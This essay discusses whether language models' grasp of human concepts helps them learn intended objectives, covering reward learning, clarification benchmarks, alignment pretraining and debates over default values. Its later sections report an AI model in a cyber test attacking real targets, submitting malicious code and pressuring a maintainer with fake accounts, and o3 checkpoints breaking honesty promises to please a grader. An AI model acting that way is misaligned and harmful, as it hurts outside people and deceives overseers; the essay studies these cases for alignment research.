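A language model may not have to search for the people, because people wrote its training data and much of that data is about them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that programmers who want an AI to promote happiness can't define the word using only other words, because the definition has to end in mathematical operations and locations in a computer's memory. Language models don't need such a definition, because they learn what "happiness" means from how people use the word. They learn "death", "suffering" and "person" the same way. If a child asks a current model how to get to the farm where her old dog went to live, the model can infer that the dog has died and suggest that she ask her parents.

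This knowledge could help most with proposing alternative objectives and choosing among them. The CoinRun agent apparently didn't represent the coin at all. A language model given a description of the training levels could name both the coin and the right-hand end as possible goals, and could rank the coin first because games usually reward players for collecting coins. Its prior odds would then come from human habits instead of from what is easy for a network to learn.

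### Interpreting what people show and say

Merker and colleagues used a language model to estimate which features a robot's user doesn't care about. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) trained a robot's reward model on similar judgments. Their robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers represent each moment *s*, giving the position and angle of the robot's hand and the positions of the things around it. A user demonstrates a route and adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". The route alone fits many rewards, because a path that avoids the laptop may also happen to pass close to the person.

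The language model reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (*m*ⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (*m*ⱼ = 0). During training, the reward model *r* pays a penalty for responding to the irrelevant ones:

Σⱼ (1 − *m*ⱼ) |*r*(*s*⁽ʲ⁾) − *r*(*s*)|

where *s*⁽ʲ⁾ is the same moment with a random change to number *j*. In simulation, this method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that used the instruction without marking any numbers. It also tolerated mistakes by the language model. When the researchers deleted the supposedly irrelevant numbers instead, the learned reward was poor, probably because a wrong mark then removed useful information completely.

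Sometimes the user says only "Stay away". The language model then compares the demonstration with the shortest route between the same two points and explains the difference. If the arm made a detour around the laptop, the model completes the instruction with "from the laptop". With only the vague instruction, about 53% of the numbers the model marked as relevant were relevant. Completing the instruction first raised this to 71%, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start.

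The right reading was among the language model's suggestions 76.4% of the time, so this method, like diversification, can miss it. The model suggested only 1.12 readings on average, so it rarely offered an alternative. The test was also easy, with only three objects that the user might want the arm to approach or avoid. To train the reward models, Hwang and colleagues used the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions, but a robot couldn't have identified that round by itself.

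They also told the language model what each of the 19 numbers stood for. The model used its knowledge of laptops, but a person had linked the word "laptop" to three of those numbers. If a network has learned its own features, somebody or something still has to link them to words before a language model can reason about them.

### Knowing when to ask

Armstrong's imagined AI could detect that a picture was odd, but it lacked the human concepts to ask its programmers about it. Language models can ask good questions but seldom do. In *When Search Agents Should Ask*, a 2026 test of agents that search for information, Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task under a neutral prompt, but its questions scored 94.7% and 89.5% on two measures of how well they worked.

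Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models correctly classified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when given only the question, the models nearly always answered it, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training is responsible, because human raters reward answers that seem helpful.

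These figures may overstate the models' ability to recognise ambiguity. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would have classified all the ambiguous ones correctly.

Newer models don't necessarily ask for clarification more often. In an experiment in which models had to place pieces according to instructions, GPT-5 asked in 23.8% of text-based turns, and the later GPT-5.5 in 8.8%. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that the models asked more often when they were less certain which piece the speaker meant, but that this uncertainty was too weak a signal to trigger questions reliably.

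Agents that carry out longer tasks have to notice gaps in their instructions as they work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions in the instructions. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races, but the instructions don't define "quick". The agents could ask for missing information, but they received it only if their question concerned a real gap. With complete instructions, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to find the gaps themselves, they solved between 5% and just under 40% of the database tasks, and the best model solved only about a tenth of the programming tasks.

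A model must resolve every gap to complete a task, so missing one is enough to fail. The best model on the database tasks found 61% of the gaps. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all the gaps in a four-gap task in only about 14% of single attempts. Many gaps weren't visible in the request, and without access to the database, the share this model found dropped to 11%.

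They also showed that training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. They rewarded a model with 32 billion parameters using a version of this score:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it resolves. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%. Training improved the model's questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks. But the score requires a list of the gaps, which was available because people had inserted them, and nobody has such a list for an objective whose flaw they haven't noticed.

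### The parts nobody mentioned

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that ambiguity is often visible in a request, because the request contains the competing readings. A request that leaves something out, however, can look complete. To measure how agents respond to both problems, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks for *AM-Bench*: one with complete instructions, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Five recent models, each combined with four agent programs, made 20,160 attempts. The researchers judged every attempt against the complete instructions.

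| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

When the constraints were missing, the agents finished about as many tasks as before, but every attempt that finished the task violated at least one constraint. Nobody had told the agents the constraints, and the researchers had deliberately provided tools that violated them, so this wasn't disobedience. But people often leave out constraints, as Alice did when she forgot to mention lava to her robot. An assistant with human concepts could sometimes guess them. For example, one scheduling task left out a ban on looking at protected information.

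An agent that is missing a goal can't proceed, which gives it a reason to ask, but a missing constraint doesn't stop it from working. Huang and colleagues estimated how often an agent would succeed if it received complete instructions whenever it asked a question. They replaced the result of each attempt that included a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 points when the constraints were missing.

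### How background text changes what a model learns

In all these experiments, the language model interpreted somebody else's objective. Its training text may also affect which objective the model itself acquires. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was added documents, written by other language models, in which AI systems behaved well or badly.

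The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable action. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own. The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers left the other 1,503 out of the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the unacceptable action.

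| What the model read about AI | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% is the most informative result, because no added document was based on those scenarios. The model had learned something about how a good AI behaves and applied it to other cases, though these weren't entirely new, since both sets of scenarios came from writing about AI safety and covered similar risks. Adding good examples also helped more than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model without such text knows too little about these situations, whereas many of the good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it.

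All four models then received the same further training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the unacceptable action in 34% of the first set of scenarios, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about AI behaving well. The further training underspecified what to do in these scenarios, so the difference came from the earlier text. Designers could therefore influence the outcome by adding text, even late in pretraining. Documents added only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as documents added throughout.

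But choosing between two written actions is a weak test of values. A model could learn from the documents which action people expect an AI to choose and still do something else in a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they measured tendencies, not the ability to carry out harmful plans, for which their models were too small. The documents also lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points and did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

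### Is it generalisation, or more data?

Armstrong doubts that current models can extend human concepts to new situations. One of his examples is a classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood on snow. A modern image model could probably tell wolves from huskies easily, but he attributes this to all the wolves and dogs in its training data. In his view, developers have added data until the old test now falls within the training distribution.

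Armstrong is right that passing an old test is weak evidence about situations with no data. The same doubt applies when a language model names the coin as the goal of CoinRun, since the model has probably read about the agents that ran past the coin. Still, extra data can teach a model what a wolf is, just as people learn this from wolves they have seen elsewhere. Pretraining also affects how well a system can separate rival interpretations, as Benoit and colleagues found for diversification. A fair test of Armstrong's claim needs shortcuts in material too new to be in the training data.

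Armstrong improvised a test based on the story that Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described a similar scene to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, without mentioning a chicken. In his version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this one is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Another listener objects that this fellow fits the definition.

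The model agreed with the second listener. It recognised the similarity to the story about Plato and recommended a plucked bird as a better counterexample, but it didn't consider that the small, pale fellow might be a plucked bird. Armstrong concludes that language models are good at discussing concepts once somebody has chosen the relevant ones, but don't notice when a description leaves out relevant concepts. This could matter a great deal, because a selective description can make slavery sound ideal.

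The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. It consists of one answer to one prompt, and "fellows" usually means people, as Armstrong admits. He doesn't compare the model with human readers, many of whom would probably make the same assumption. A reader also objected that Diogenes' audience could see the chicken, whereas the model was given only a few words.

Armstrong also makes the broader claim that language models lack *strong generalisation*, his term for the abilities that let people plan and act in unfamiliar situations without losing track of what is going on. In 2026, language models found proofs that settled open mathematical problems, which counts against the broadest version of this claim. Nobody had published these proofs before, so the models weren't repeating answers from their training data.

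But mathematicians can check proofs. Thousands of agents can try different approaches, and a program can verify every step and reject the failures. If the same agents proposed 10,000 ways to extend the concept of death to patients with rebuilt brains, no program could identify the right one, because observations can't settle a question of value. The proofs therefore show that language models can go well beyond their data when a reliable check exists, but they provide much less evidence about values. Armstrong says his research programme doesn't depend on the broader claim, and that it would become more urgent if models generalised well.

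### Knowing what people want and doing it

A model can also understand a value correctly and still not act on it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model was deliberately given internet access, and its usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In October, AISI (2026) reported that in the most serious case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. No harm resulted.

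Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation to find out why this had happened. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

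The model reasoned that its targets were simulated, but that can't fully explain its behaviour, because it attacked even where it described the harm as real in its own answers. It could apply the concepts of harm and of a real person when asked, so teaching it more about them wouldn't have solved the problem. With ambiguous questions, Su and Cardie's models had a milder version of the same gap between applying a concept when asked and acting on it.

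Training can widen such a gap. Developers train language models using a *grader*, an automated process that scores the models' answers. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that does what its developers want behaves exactly like one that does what it thinks the grader rewards. To distinguish the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, while the company's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

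The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

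The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. The trend also appeared on average across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied. The documents in those evaluations concerned harmless matters such as programming style. These results don't show how the released o3 behaves, because the researchers tested versions without safety training.

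Knowledge of people and institutions can help a system find the intended objective, but it also lets the system learn to please the grader instead, an objective that fits the training data extremely well. The CoinRun agent had no concept of a grader, so it couldn't have learned this objective. More varied training helped in CoinRun but may not solve this problem, because the reward always comes from the grader. Pleasing the grader earns the same reward as pursuing the intended objective when the grader is right, and training favours it when the grader is wrong.

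### Are good values the default?

Researchers disagree about whether learning human concepts from text makes good values likely. One optimist is davidad, who directs a programme on safeguarded AI at the British research agency ARIA. In the dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad), he argues that current models are already "in the right basin", meaning that further development, including AI systems improving themselves, will probably lead to an acceptable outcome even though the models have flaws. He still puts the risk at 5% to 8%, which he considers unacceptable.

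His main argument is that good values take a huge number of bits to specify, perhaps gigabits, so a system that learns only from rewards is very unlikely to acquire them. His example of such a system is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. But he argues that human literature contains enough bits, and a language model learns from it before it starts to pursue goals. If he is right, pretraining narrows the candidate values until a little guidance is enough to choose between them, much as the shared network and the unlabelled data narrowed the candidates in DivDis.

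His optimism also depends on the philosophical view that independent minds will converge on principles such as compassion and non-coercion. Steiner's doubts about a true set of human values make that hard to assume. Someone who rejects that view can still accept the argument about information, but has less reason to expect a system that repeatedly improves itself to keep its original values.

Armstrong expects values to generalise badly by default. He argues that a more capable AI will know which action people would consider best, but won't necessarily take it. He therefore wants an AI's goals to include, from the beginning, a method for extending values, though he hasn't disclosed how the method would work. One of his readers took an intermediate position, arguing that models learn from human writing and so inherit human values along with the human tendency to follow them less reliably when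 nobody is watching.

*Alignment Pretraining* supports davidad, because the effect of training on text about good behaviour extended to other scenarios and survived further training. The o3 results support Armstrong, because a model that understood honesty became more willing to abandon it for a reward. But the two experiments used different kinds of training. Tice and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to make models more likely to pursue the grader's approval. A more direct test would train a larger model on documents about well-behaved AI, put it through a long run of reinforcement learning like o3's, and measure whether it still keeps its promises when it believes the grader rewards breaking them.
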